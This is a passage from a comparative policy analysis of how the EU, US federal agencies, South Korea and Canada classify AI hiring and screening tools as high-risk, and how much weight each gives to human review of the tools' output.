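### A CV parser and a ranking tool

A CV parser turns a CV into structured data, for example by copying names, dates, degrees and job titles into fixed fields. A ranking tool orders applicants by how well they seem to fit the job. Both process the same CVs, and an employer might buy them from the same vendor. The table applies the Commission's general criteria to several versions of the software.

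| What the software does | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies details from each CV into fixed fields | Exempt under the filter | It changes the format of the data without judging the applicant. |
| Marks exact duplicates and incomplete forms | Exempt under the filter | The checks are procedural. |
| Labels applicants "strong" or "weak" | High-risk | The labels evaluate applicants, which is profiling. |
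| Ranks all 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads every application | High-risk | Ranking is an evaluation, however careful the recruiter is. |
| Recommends 600 rejections, and a staff member signs each one | High-risk | The recommendations evaluate applicants, and the signatures do not change the task. |
| Copies details into fields that a ranking tool then uses | High-risk | The parser and the ranking tool count as one system. |

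A small new feature can move a parser into the high-risk category. Calculating how many years someone has worked is arithmetic, but calculating their years of *relevant* experience requires a judgement about which jobs count. A parser that adds the second calculation would probably lose the exemption, even if the vendor sees it as a minor improvement.

An exempt parser can still harm applicants. Suppose it often fails to recognise foreign degrees, and the recruiter searches the table for people with a degree. Some qualified applicants will not appear in the results, although no software ranked or rejected them. If this happens to 30 of the 1,000 applicants, the effect on them is much the same as that of a bad recommendation. The provider could reply that the recruiter chose to search that way and could have read the CVs, but the Commission rejects this argument about human involvement for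 ranking tools, and it is not obviously stronger here.

### Why human involvement has no weight

The reason in paragraph 70, that a person's involvement cannot change a system's purpose, is true but doesn't explain why legislators made purpose the test. The way the Act works suggests some better reasons.

The provider has to classify the system before selling it or putting it into service, when no recruiter has reviewed anything yet. It may later sell the tool to 100 employers, whose staff may read every application or none. If classification depended on how much each employer reviewed, the same product would be high-risk for one customer and not for another, and its status might change when a recruiter resigned. The Commission also stresses that a classification has the same effect in every member state, which would be hard to achieve if it depended on each customer's staff.

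This is a good reason to ignore what reviewers actually do, but it does not explain why the Act also ignores what the provider requires of them. The definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use, so a vendor could specify before the first sale that a recruiter must read every application. An employer that builds its own tool also knows who will review its output. Legislators could have counted human review in these cases without making classification depend on events after the sale.

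A stronger reason is that human oversight is one of the duties that a high-risk classification triggers. Suppose the law exempted any system that people oversee well. The employer's screening tool would qualify, because trained recruiters check each recommendation. But the exemption would remove the duty to oversee the tool, so the employer could replace the recruiters with one untrained temp who has a daily quota, even though the recruiters' checks were the reason for the exemption.

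Legislators could avoid this by making the exemption last only as long as the oversight does. The filter already contains a similar condition, under which a system that detects patterns in earlier decisions must not change them without proper human review. But someone would then have to define adequate review for every kind of system, keep records of it and inspect them. That would bring back much of the oversight duty, so the exemption would save less work than it seems to. It would also free the employer from other duties, such as testing and data governance, which can reveal problems that a person reviewing one application at a time cannot see.

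The third reason is that if a quick signature from a nominal reviewer were enough to avoid the high-risk rules, every vendor would have a reason to add an approval button to its product.

A law could still give weight to genuine review by demanding evidence that reviewers examine the cases, but that evidence is hard to get. An authority can read the software's documentation and run it to find out whether it ranks people. To find out whether recruiters read the applications, it has to investigate each employer, usually after the rejections have gone out. Providers can also abuse the filter, because they assess themselves, but a false claim about what software does is easier to disprove than a false claim about how carefully people use it.

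### Tools with little influence

The main objection to the EU's approach is that it covers tools that hardly affect decisions. Suppose a recruiter at a small company reads all twelve applications for a job and decides whom to interview. She then checks an AI system's scores as a second opinion and almost never changes her mind. The system is high-risk, just like one that rejects 600 people before anyone has read their CVs.

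The filter does not exempt this system. Scoring applicants is not a narrow procedural task, and it is not preparatory, because it evaluates the applicants and comes after the recruiter's assessment. If the scores point to a different choice, they do more than improve her work. The system also evaluates each applicant afresh, so it is not just comparing her decisions with earlier ones. Even if it met one of the conditions, it would still be high-risk because it profiles the applicants. A trial showing that the scores changed only one decision in 1,000 would not matter, because the Commission allows no separate argument about risk.

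The filter therefore answers the objection for clerical software, but not for software that evaluates people and has little influence on the result. The best argument for covering the second kind is that its influence depends on the customer. A score that one recruiter ignores may decide the outcome at a company where nobody has time to read the applications, and the provider sells the same system to both. Covering the system creates some unnecessary work for the careful company but protects applicants at the careless one. Whether the protection justifies the work depends on how much compliance costs and how many recruiters ignore the scores, and both are hard to know before the rules apply.

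Legislators accepted a version of the objection for products when they narrowed the definition of a safety component. For listed uses, they reduced some of the compliance work instead. Under the European Union's July amendments, small and medium-sized companies can provide simplified technical documentation, and any provider's quality management can be proportionate to its size. But a company's size is a poor measure of its software's influence, so a small vendor whose tool decides who gets hired can use the simplified documentation, while a large vendor whose score everyone ignores cannot.

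The Commission can also add filter conditions or change the existing ones without a new law. It could use this power to exempt software whose influence is demonstrably low. That would probably not help the recruiter's scoring system, because the power covers the conditions and not the exception for profiling, which would still apply.

### When the rules start to apply

The July amendments delayed the high-risk rules for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The delay also covers the classification rules in Article 6, so the vendor of the screening tool has no legal duty to classify it yet.

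Legislators postponed the rules mainly because the harmonised standards were late and member states had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards, so providers may have to comply before all the standards are ready.

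The grace period for systems already on the market covers a type and model of system, including copies sold later, and lasts until the design changes significantly. If the vendor lawfully sells its screening tool to one employer before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to new customers after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements.

The grace period gives vendors a reason to launch early, though Legal 500 warns that a later design change could still bring a system under the rules. Vendors update software often, so many systems may lose the grace period quickly. It also gives vendors a reason to put off major improvements. If a vendor had to redesign a tool because it treated women unfairly, the redesign could trigger all the duties the vendor had avoided until then.

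## Classification by the basis of the decision in US federal agencies

In the EU, the vendor of the screening tool classifies its product once for all customers. A US federal agency classifies its own use of AI, and the result depends largely on what its officials do with the output. Two agencies could therefore use the same software and correctly reach opposite classifications. An agency's classification could also change, for example if its officials stopped reading the files.

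### The two parts of the definition

Under Vought's definition in M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six listed interests, such as access to jobs.

Software that assigns meeting rooms without anyone checking meets only the condition about the basis, because room assignments have little effect on anyone. If software corrects the spelling in a dismissal letter, it meets only the condition about the effect, because the dismissal was not based on its corrections.

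Hiring tools usually meet the condition about effects, because a rejected applicant loses access to a job. Their classification then depends on whether the output is a principal basis for the decision, a term that Vought does not define. He writes "a principal basis" and not "the principal basis", which suggests that a decision can have more than one. If an official rejects an applicant partly because of a low AI score and partly because of a weak work sample that she read herself, the score could be a principal basis even if it mattered no more than the work sample.

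Vought also limits what counts as AI. Software that only follows rules people wrote is not covered, so a form that rejects everyone who answers "no" to a question about citizenship needs no determination. Even a very simple statistical model counts, because he allows no exception for a lack of technical complexity. The requirements apply to the AI function, not to the whole computer system around it. An agency whose recruitment website ranks applicants would have to classify the ranking, but not the page where people upload their CVs.

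### The presumed list

Fifteen categories of use are presumed high-impact. They include traffic control, robots that could injure people, medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding on benefits. The category for federal employment covers pre-employment screening, pay, promotion, performance management, dismissal and moving workers to new tasks or teams. Another category includes detecting fraud against government services, a use that Colorado's legislators left out of their law.

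The list is not exhaustive, and Vought tells agencies to base their final decision on the definition. For example, education is no longer on the list. But if an agency let AI decide which pupils to expel from a school it runs, that use would still be high-impact, because access to education is one of the six interests.

An agency can rebut the presumption that a particular use is high-impact by showing that it does not meet the definition. In principle the agency could argue that the decision has no significant effect, but in hiring the only realistic argument is that the AI output is not a principal basis for the decision. After notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing, the agency can go ahead without approval unless the Chief AI Officer reverses its conclusion. The Chief AI Officer must give the determination to OMB on request.

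### Human oversight and footnote 27

Vought's statement that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight comes directly after footnote 27, which excludes AI whose output is not really a principal basis for a decision. An agency that employs reviewers might cite the footnote to argue that its use is not high-impact, and a critic might cite the statement to dispute this.

The two are consistent because oversight and the basis of a decision can vary separately. An official can sign every rejection that the tool recommends without opening a file, so that a person is involved in every decision but the recommendation is still the reason for it. An AI program might also sort incoming documents into folders without oversight, while a rule written by staff determines who is eligible. The program is then not the reason for any decision.

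Uses below the threshold can still cause harm. Vought says that using AI creates risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, or when it declines to act and nobody notices that a decision took place. For example, a search might leave a qualified applicant out of its results. However, the minimum practices apply only to uses that meet the definition.

### The hiring memo from the Office of Personnel Management

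The most detailed official interpretation of the test concerns hiring. On 27 August 2026, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, sent agencies a memo. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) urges them to use more AI in recruitment.

In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, explains the motive, saying that agencies were too cautious and tended to treat any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. The government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, against a target of 80. Starr adds that a human resources employee who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while other parts of the agency benefit from faster hiring.

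The memo has limited authority. Kupor consulted OMB, but his assessments are OPM's views, not OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if the memo conflicts with it. He says he does not intend to impose stricter requirements than M-25-21. His safeguards therefore bind agencies only to the extent that he reads Vought's definition correctly, and an agency that failed one of them could still argue that its AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

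In Kupor's view, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an appropriate official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. He says this is because the official's review and evaluation "supply the decision's own justification", not because human oversight exempts the use. He calls the inquiry "functional, not formal" and tells agencies to identify what in fact justifies the decision in the documented workflow. An output that a person merely approves can still be a principal basis.

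Agencies are to check first whether the use is on the presumed list or may meet the definition, then whether the output is a principal basis for the decision, and finally whether other conditions apply. This order makes clear that the presumption is not limited to AI that is already a principal basis. Kupor presumes that résumé screening is high-impact because its output *may* be a principal basis, and requires a documented determination if the agency concludes otherwise.

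### From drafting to scoring

Kupor applies the test to seven kinds of use and, for each, describes conditions under which the output is typically not a principal basis for the decision. The table lists the main conditions.

| What the AI does | Typically not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts job descriptions and announcements | The responsible official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without a substantive, documented review |
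| Drafts interview questions and scoring criteria | Officials also validate the draft against the duties of the job | Nobody performs and documents that validation before use |
| Checks eligibility and minimum qualifications | The AI finds and summarises evidence, and an official decides on the whole record | Officials ratify the output without independently reviewing the record |
| Recommends whom to reject, refer or select | The reasons trace to the application, and the official records an independent conclusion | The official's reasons only restate the AI's, without verification |
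| Scores or ranks applicants | Each score traces to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers, and an official certifies it | Nobody can trace or review how the AI reached the score |
| Checks a file before a job offer | The AI only points out administrative problems, which staff verify | The output influences a candidate's rating, ranking or eligibility |
| Analyses completed hiring | The results describe overall patterns | The agency reuses them in a decision about an identifiable person, which needs its own assessment |

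Drafting can cause harm because interview questions and scoring criteria affect every applicant. If an AI drafts a requirement for experience that the job does not need, even careful officials will reject people who lack it. Kupor relies on the validation that federal hiring rules already require, including the involvement of people who know the job.

A change to OPM's personnel regulations may make the validation less uniform. In 2026 OPM removed references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal guidelines on how employers should test their selection methods, after the Justice Department concluded on 9 June that the guidelines were unlawful. Kupor's memo still requires validation, but agencies have lost one common reference for how to do it.

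For eligibility checks, the AI must identify the documents behind each finding, and the official must have access to them. Kupor wants the agency to ensure that the official "would reach the same result" by reviewing the source documents. This could mean that the official must read them, or that the official can trust a tool that is usually right. Kupor also requires agencies to sample for accuracy enough to support "the official's reliance" on the output. But an official who relies on a summary because 50 others were accurate has not independently reviewed this applicant's record. The stricter reading fits the rest of the row better, since Kupor says elsewhere in it that the official reviews the entire package.

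The US and EU approaches differ most on scoring. In the EU, a tool that scores applicants is high-risk however a recruiter uses it. Kupor does not mention scoring in the memo's main list of uses that are generally not high-impact, but he accepts it on conditions in the detailed table. Each score must trace to the crediting plan, the agency document that sets how many points each kind of experience earns. An official can then review how the AI derived the score, "including in summary form", and certify that it follows from the plan. The AI may be the only scorer, provided the official has a reviewable basis for certifying the result.

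Suppose the plan gives up to ten points for experience managing budgets. The tool awards six and cites a line in the CV about a budget of $2 million. The official can confirm that the line exists and that six is a reasonable score, but this takes less judgement than deciding what the score should be. If eight would have been just as reasonable, the tool chose between them, and the two-point difference may decide who gets an interview.

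Kupor answers that in such a case "the plan and the applicant's submission supply the justification". By itself, this argument would also cover a fully automatic rejection, which the CV and the job requirements justify whenever it is correct, even though the AI's output is still the basis of that decision. The classification of scoring tools therefore depends on how much the official must do before certifying a score, and the memo is least precise about this.

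### The screening tool with two kinds of official

Suppose a federal agency uses the screening tool to fill an accounting job that requires three years' experience. The tool recommends rejecting 600 of the 1,000 applicants for not meeting the requirement. Pre-employment screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the agency must treat this use as high-impact unless it can show that the recommendations are not a principal basis for its decisions.

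For each of the 600, an official reads the whole application and compares the work history with the requirement. She writes her own reason and cites the dates on the CV. If the tool has overlooked two years of accounting work because the applicant's job title was "finance assistant", she finds them and keeps the applicant in. The remaining rejections are based on the evidence and her judgement. Under Kupor's test, the agency can document this and conclude that the use is not high-impact.

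**Officials who ratify the output.** An official approves a list of 600 names, each with a reason written by the tool. One applicant's file contains the reason "does not have three years' experience" and the official's signature, but nobody has looked at the CV. The use is high-impact, so the agency must follow the minimum practices. It would be high-impact even if all 600 recommendations were right, because the test is what the decision rests on, not whether it is correct.

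Both offices produce 600 signatures and 600 written reasons. They differ in how the reasons came about, which may not be clear from the final files alone.

Many offices would probably fall in between. An official might read the first 60 files carefully, find no mistakes and approve the other 540 in an afternoon. Kupor gives no percentage at which review stops being good enough. But under Vought's definition, the tool's output would be a principal basis for 540 decisions that each affect someone's access to a job, so the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

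Even the careful officials have not opened the 400 applications that the tool let through, so its output is the only basis for finding those applicants eligible. Those applicants benefit, but one who lacks the required experience may take the job from a qualified competitor. Kupor asks for particular attention to decisions that remove applicants, which may imply that lighter checks are enough for the rest, but he does not say that officials can skip those checks. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,000 applications would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

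This makes the policy's goal of speeding up hiring harder to meet, because the tool saves less time when officials do more of the work. In Starr's example, an AI highlights the relevant lines of a résumé, and the official considers the whole package. This could make reading faster without replacing it, but it would change the process less than a tool that recommends 600 rejections.

### The model determination

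An agency that rebuts the presumption has to write down why. In Appendix B, Kupor offers optional wording for the notice to the Chief AI Officer. The official names the tool and its task, says whether the use is on the presumed list, and describes what in the workflow keeps the output from being a principal basis for the decision. The official then ticks a box for "high-impact" or "not high-impact" and briefly explains why. A request to waive a minimum practice has to go in a separate document, which makes sense because only high-impact uses need waivers.

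For the screening tool, the careful agency and the agency whose officials approve the tool's output could both write that officials compare every application with the job requirements and record their own reasons. The model wording does not require them to state how many applications each official handles, how much time officials have or how often they disagree with the tool.

The wording commits the agency to revisit the determination if the tool, the criteria, the workflow or the context changes materially, or if tests or audits show that the review controls are not working as documented. This is OPM's best safeguard against nominal review, because it ties the classification to what officials do after the paperwork is finished. Its weakness is that it depends on someone running the audit. A negative determination removes the duty to monitor the system under M-25-21, and the periodic checks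 that Kupor keeps cover matters such as veterans' preference and privacy, not whether officials read the files. His conditions for eligibility screening include sampling, but its purpose is to establish that the AI is accurate. OPM also plans to cover AI-assisted processes when it oversees agencies that examine applicants under authority it has delegated to them, which could provide an outside check.

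An auditor would also need both the AI's reasons and the official's, to check whether the official merely restated the AI's. Under the *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* from the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), AI material can become a federal record when an agency relies on it in making a decision. But some of these records may be "intermediary", which means the agency may destroy them once it has created the next record. If an agency treated the tool's draft reasons this way, only the official's version would survive. Kupor's requirement that each hiring action remain documented and auditable is a good reason to keep both.

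### The case for following the facts of use

The US test works better than the EU's for a recruiter who reads all twelve applications before she looks at the AI's scores. In a federal agency, her system would probably not be high-impact, because her own reading justifies her choices. The agency also does not need an impact assessment for software that drafts a job announcement if an official then rewrites it.

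Kupor says that formal approval is not enough, so under the test, at least on paper, a vendor cannot remove its customers' duties by adding an approval button.

Some people outside government welcomed the memo with reservations. Gabe Menchaca of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, worked at OMB under President Biden. In Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026), he says agencies avoid risk and tend to wait for OPM's permission, so helping them sort out what does not count as high-impact was "quite a good impulse". In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, calls the guidance generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. He had earlier said in *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*,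 published by the privacy association IAPP, that M-25-21 would be easier to apply than the old two-category rules because agencies have to make only one determination.

### The agency's own account

This test worsens the conflict of interest in agencies classifying their own AI, because an agency's case depends on how it describes its own reviewers. Even honest officials can overestimate how carefully their colleagues read. OPM has also told agencies that they may be harming the quality of their hiring by not using AI. Kupor states that his memo gives nobody enforceable rights.

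Anex-Ries worries mainly about how agencies interpret "principal basis". He says they have often concluded that a tool is not high-impact if it does not directly make the decision, even though such a tool can strongly affect the outcome. This reasoning is wrong under both Vought's definition, which covers AI that supplies a main reason for a decision someone else makes, and Kupor's, under which a recommendation that an official merely approves is a principal basis. The criticism therefore applies more to agencies' habits than to OPM's text. But a busy official may remember that résumé screening is "generally not high-impact" and forget the conditions in the appendix.

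Agencies report very different shares of high-impact AI uses under the same definition. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classified two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact. The share was 23% at the Department of Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Some of the gap must come from differences in the agencies' work, and the figures do not prove that any particular use is misclassified. Still, it is surprising that a health department reports almost no AI that matters to health and safety, and HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about its process.

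FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's revised list moved several uses from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". The department explained that one of these, a visa database that uses facial recognition to help detect fraud, works as an advanced search function and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. It gave no reason for its determination on an identity app for travellers.

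The same list included a similar screening tool, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement began using in January 2026 to help screen résumés. The agency labelled the use high-impact and has since retired the tool. Weeks after FedScoop's report, Kupor advised that résumé screening is generally not high-impact if an official bases the decision on the whole record. An agency could now adopt the same kind of tool and classify it as not high-impact, and would have good reason to if its officials do read the files.

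### Oversight as an exemption

Kupor's distinction between oversight and justification is sound, but the two are hard to separate in hiring. An official who sees the AI's recommendation can justify a decision independently only by reviewing the case, and that review is a form of human oversight. This brings back the circularity that EU legislators avoided, because an agency that reviews well is exempt from the duty to oversee. OPM tries to address this by letting a determination that a system is not high-impact stand only while the review works, so the agency has to prove that it does.

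Treating the reasons on file as the basis of the decision has a further problem. An official who has just read "does not meet the requirement" may look at a borderline CV and see what is missing, while the same official without the recommendation might have seen enough. She could then write an accurate reason, with references to the CV, for a rejection she would not otherwise have made. The record would justify her decision, but if the basis of a decision is what caused it, the AI decided the case. Kupor's requirement that the official would reach the same result from the source documents is meant to address this problem, but careful readers may reach different results for borderline applicants.

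The conditions for individual decisions also do not require comparing groups of applicants. Kupor says agencies could use AI to find unequal patterns in completed hiring, but he does not make this a condition for classifying a screening tool as not high-impact.

Federal News Network reports that Menchaca and Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on improving government, doubt whether federal human resources offices have the staff and training for new tools. Menchaca expects résumé screening to be the hardest part of the guidance to put into practice. Human resources staff, like AI, may miss what an expert in the job would see, and agencies have long struggled to involve those experts. Mattingley wants agencies to pilot and evaluate the tools first, and asks whether they are automating "an already broken process".

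At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Department of Agriculture, went further and called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with few privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people involved. Neither was talking about hiring, and one official's remark does not show what happens in other departments. But an agency that lacks the staff to read each file cannot truthfully make the argument that OPM offers. If it uses the screening tool anyway, that use is high-impact.

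## Human involvement as one factor among several

South Korea and Canada consider who makes the decision together with other factors, such as how badly a mistake would hurt someone and whether it could be undone. South Korean companies weigh these factors by judgement, while Canadian federal departments score them on a questionnaire. This approach falls between those of the EU, where a recruiter's careful reading of every application does not change how a screening tool is classified, and US agencies, where it can determine the classification. The EU has a similar list of factors, but the Commission uses it to decide which uses belong on the high-risk list, and providers cannot use it to contest the classification of their own products.

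### South Korea's two steps

South Korea's AI Basic Act classifies an AI system as high-impact if it operates in a listed area and is likely to significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights, or to put them at risk. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a guideline on companies' duties, lists ten areas: energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, government decisions about public services, and the assessment of pupils up to secondary school.

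A company can usually tell whether its system is on this list, but judging the impact is harder. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee summarised an early version of the ministry's classification guidelines in *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). Under that version, companies were to consider the importance of the rights at stake and how much the AI increases the risk to those rights, given the system's purpose, functions and context of use. They could also take into account the system's benefits and whether society accepts it. The ministry recommended numerical indicators but did not want companies to rely on them alone.

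Counting a system's benefits when deciding whether it is high-impact could weaken the classification test. A hospital's triage software may shorten waiting times for thousands of patients and still send home someone who is having a heart attack. The shorter waits are a good reason to use the software, but they don't justify skipping the checks that might find such a mistake.

The Act's definition does not mention human involvement, but the ministry's guidelines do. The ministry released them on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, and adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*. Andrew Eichen, writing for IAPP, reports that human oversight is a recurring criterion across the listed areas, though he does not specify which January version he describes. He writes that a system is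 generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision, but is more likely to be high-impact if the review is largely a formality or the decision relies substantively on the output.

Eichen attributes the whole impact step to the ministry because he reads the Act as suggesting that all AI in the listed areas is high-impact. That seems wrong, since the Act's definition itself requires a likely significant impact or risk. But the ministry did add the idea that a human decision can keep a system out of the high-impact category. Its guidelines are not legally binding, so a judge could conclude that a loan refusal affects someone's rights just as much when a bank employee signs it.

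### Hiring, lending and medical devices

The best-known example of high-impact AI in South Korea is a self-driving car. BizHankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect* mentions vehicles at Level 4 or above, which need no human intervention. That makes them easy to classify, but the example gives little guidance on software that advises a recruiter, a loan officer or a doctor.

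A hiring system will usually not count as high-impact if a person really makes the final decision. Suppose a South Korean company uses the screening tool from the earlier example, and a recruiter with the power to overrule it reads each of the 600 applications it recommends rejecting. On Eichen's account, the tool is generally not high-impact. It probably is high-impact if she signs a list of the 600 names without opening the files. The ministry evidently expects some hiring tools to be high-impact, because its guideline on duties includes a sample set of completed documents for recruitment.

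Lending is one of the decisions about individuals for which human review is only one consideration. Companies also ask whether the decision affects life or safety, greatly changes someone's rights, or causes harm the person can't recover from. Someone denied a small loan may find another lender the next day, but a family that loses a mortgage offer just before buying a home may lose the home too.

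Whether a medical device counts as high-impact depends on its classification under the Digital Medical Products Act, so its maker cannot avoid that status by pointing out that a doctor reads every scan and makes the final decision. Other health care software is a separate area on the list, where a doctor's judgement can presumably still count.

Cases between real review and a rubber stamp are much less clear. In the earlier example, an official reads the first 60 files carefully and approves the other 540 in an afternoon, which makes the use high-impact under US policy. A South Korean company whose recruiter did the same could argue that nobody's life is at stake, that rejected applicants can apply elsewhere, and that the recruiter had found the tool reliable in the files she read. A critic could answer that South Korea's constitution protects the freedom to choose an occupation and that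 the tool decided nine rejections in ten. The guidelines, as Eichen describes them, contain no rule for choosing between these arguments. A company that cannot decide may ask the ministry, but the ministry's answer does not bind the courts.

It is also unclear who should judge the recruiter's work. The Act gives duties to "AI business operators", which are companies that develop AI and provide it to others or use AI to offer products or services. An employer that buys the screening tool for its own recruitment looks more like a "user", which the Act defines as someone who receives an AI product or service. If so, the vendor would have to classify the tool before the sale, without knowing how carefully its customers' recruiters will review candidates. EU legislators avoided this problem by leaving human review out of the classification.

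### Too wide or too narrow

BizHankook reports that people inside and outside the industry disagree about how broadly to define high-impact AI. Some think AI should count as high-impact only if no human takes part in the final decision, as in full self-driving. Others want to include every algorithm that could infringe basic rights.

The narrower proposal would let almost any employer avoid the high-impact category with a nominal human review. The wider proposal would protect applicants from careless reviewers, but it would also cover a recruiter who reads every application herself and glances at a score afterwards. The ministry rejects both positions in its guidelines, at least for hiring and lending.

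In comments on the draft decree that implements the Act, CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, listed the scope of high-impact AI and the process for imposing extra duties among its serious concerns. It also thought the term "AI business operator" was too broad, and asked the ministry to separate the duties of companies that build systems from those of companies that use them in a service.

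Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy bureau, told BizHankook that 80 to 90 percent of the Act is about promoting industry and called it "minimal regulation". The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government will not enforce the fines for at least the first year. But according to Eichen, companies must assess their systems and document the result before deployment, so even a company whose recruiters do everything right has to show why its tool is not high-impact.

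For people who think the high-impact category is too narrow, the weight given to human review matters more than the list of areas, which already includes hiring and lending. If a good recruiter rejects an applicant after an honest review, she has little to complain about, but she usually cannot tell whether the review was honest. If the company has classified its tool as outside the category, the Act's duty to explain high-impact decisions does not help her find out.

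### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. The Directive covers systems that make administrative decisions and systems that help officers make them. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2024). A department therefore cannot avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, but the reviewer may affect how many of them apply.

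Departments complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that assigns each project to one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, in six areas.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
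| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, vulnerable groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether anyone can explain its results |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The type of decision, such as employment |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they can be reversed |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security, measures against bias |
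| **Total** | **65** | **169** | |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people or keeping an audit trail. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, which means 62 or more, it subtracts 15% from its risk score.

The department then divides its score by 169. Scores from 0% to 25% are Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% are Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% are Level III (high), and higher scores are Level IV (very high). The Directive requires more at each higher level, including stricter peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

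The questionnaire also asks whether automation will be full or partial. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2024) proposes defining automation as full if the system makes the administrative decision and partial if it supports an officer with assessments, recommendations or other outputs. Under this wording, automation would count as partial whether the officer reads every file or signs rejections without reading them. The South Korean and US tests are both meant to distinguish these two cases.

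Other proposed questions cover scale and severity, including what share of clients the tool will be used on, how long the effects could last, and how serious it would be if the tool wrongly included or overlooked someone.

The Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, which is hard to justify. A department that has never studied how long its decisions affect people would score lower than one that has studied this and found that the effects last for years.

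### The Treasury Board's own hiring pilot

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has used the questionnaire to assess a pilot project of its own. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the project, completed on an earlier version of the questionnaire, describe software called Knockri that scores job interviews. Applicants record answers to set questions. The software transcribes the answers, looks for behaviours on a list written for the job, and scores each answer by the share of the listed behaviours it contains.

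The Secretariat planned to use Knockri on about 350 applicants for administrative and executive jobs. A human resources adviser was to review every applicant, and applicants could ask for an in-person assessment instead. Reviewing every applicant is better than reviewing only the rejections, because the adviser can also catch people whom the software scored too highly.

The project received 33 risk points. Its 37 mitigation points earned the 15% reduction, which lowered the score to 28 and put the project at Level I. The role of the human decision-maker, scored as partial automation, accounted for 2 of the 33 risk points. The project got 4 points because its software connected to other IT systems and another 4 because outsiders had collected the training data.

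Human review also influenced other answers. The Secretariat called the effects of the decisions reversible and probably brief, and explained that advisers would review all the results and that they or the hiring manager would make the final decision. It earned 2 more mitigation points because people could override the software, and 1 for keeping a log of overrides. Human involvement therefore counted for more than the 2 points for partial automation, but it is hard to say how much more.

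Several answers look too favourable. The Secretariat expected little or no effect on applicants' economic interests, partly because the number of job openings stays the same however it selects people, but an applicant who loses a job to someone else still loses the salary. It also answered that the system would not use personal information as input, although the input was recordings of applicants' voices and the Secretariat was preparing a privacy assessment for the project. The Secretariat maintains the questionnaire and oversees other departments' compliance, so one would expect its own answers to be especially careful.

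Under Level I, "decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement". The Secretariat had received this rating partly because it said its advisers would review every applicant, but Level I did not require them to keep doing so. Departments now have to update an assessment when a system's functions or scope change. If the Secretariat dropped the review, it would have to answer the assessment questions again, but the new answers might not add enough points to change the level.

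### One case scored twice

To see how much a human decision counts today, suppose a Canadian department uses the screening tool on 1,000 applicants. The department's answers to all the risk questions except the one about automation total 58 points, and it has too few mitigation points to lower its score.

The Secretariat's explanation of the scoring gives the maximum for each area but not the points for each answer, so the calculation needs two assumptions: partial automation adds 2 points, as it did in the Knockri assessment, and full automation adds 4.

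1. **An officer makes the final decision.** The score is 58 + 2 = 60. Dividing by 169 gives 35.5%, which is Level II.
2. **The system makes the final decision.** The score is 58 + 4 = 62, or 36.7%, which is also Level II.

The result does not depend much on the figure of 4. Level III begins at about 86 points, so full automation would have to add about 28 points to move this project up to that level, which is more than half of the 52 points available for all 20 impact questions.

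A human decision can still change the level of a project close to a boundary.

| Other risk answers | Mitigation | Officer decides | System decides |
|---|---|---|---|
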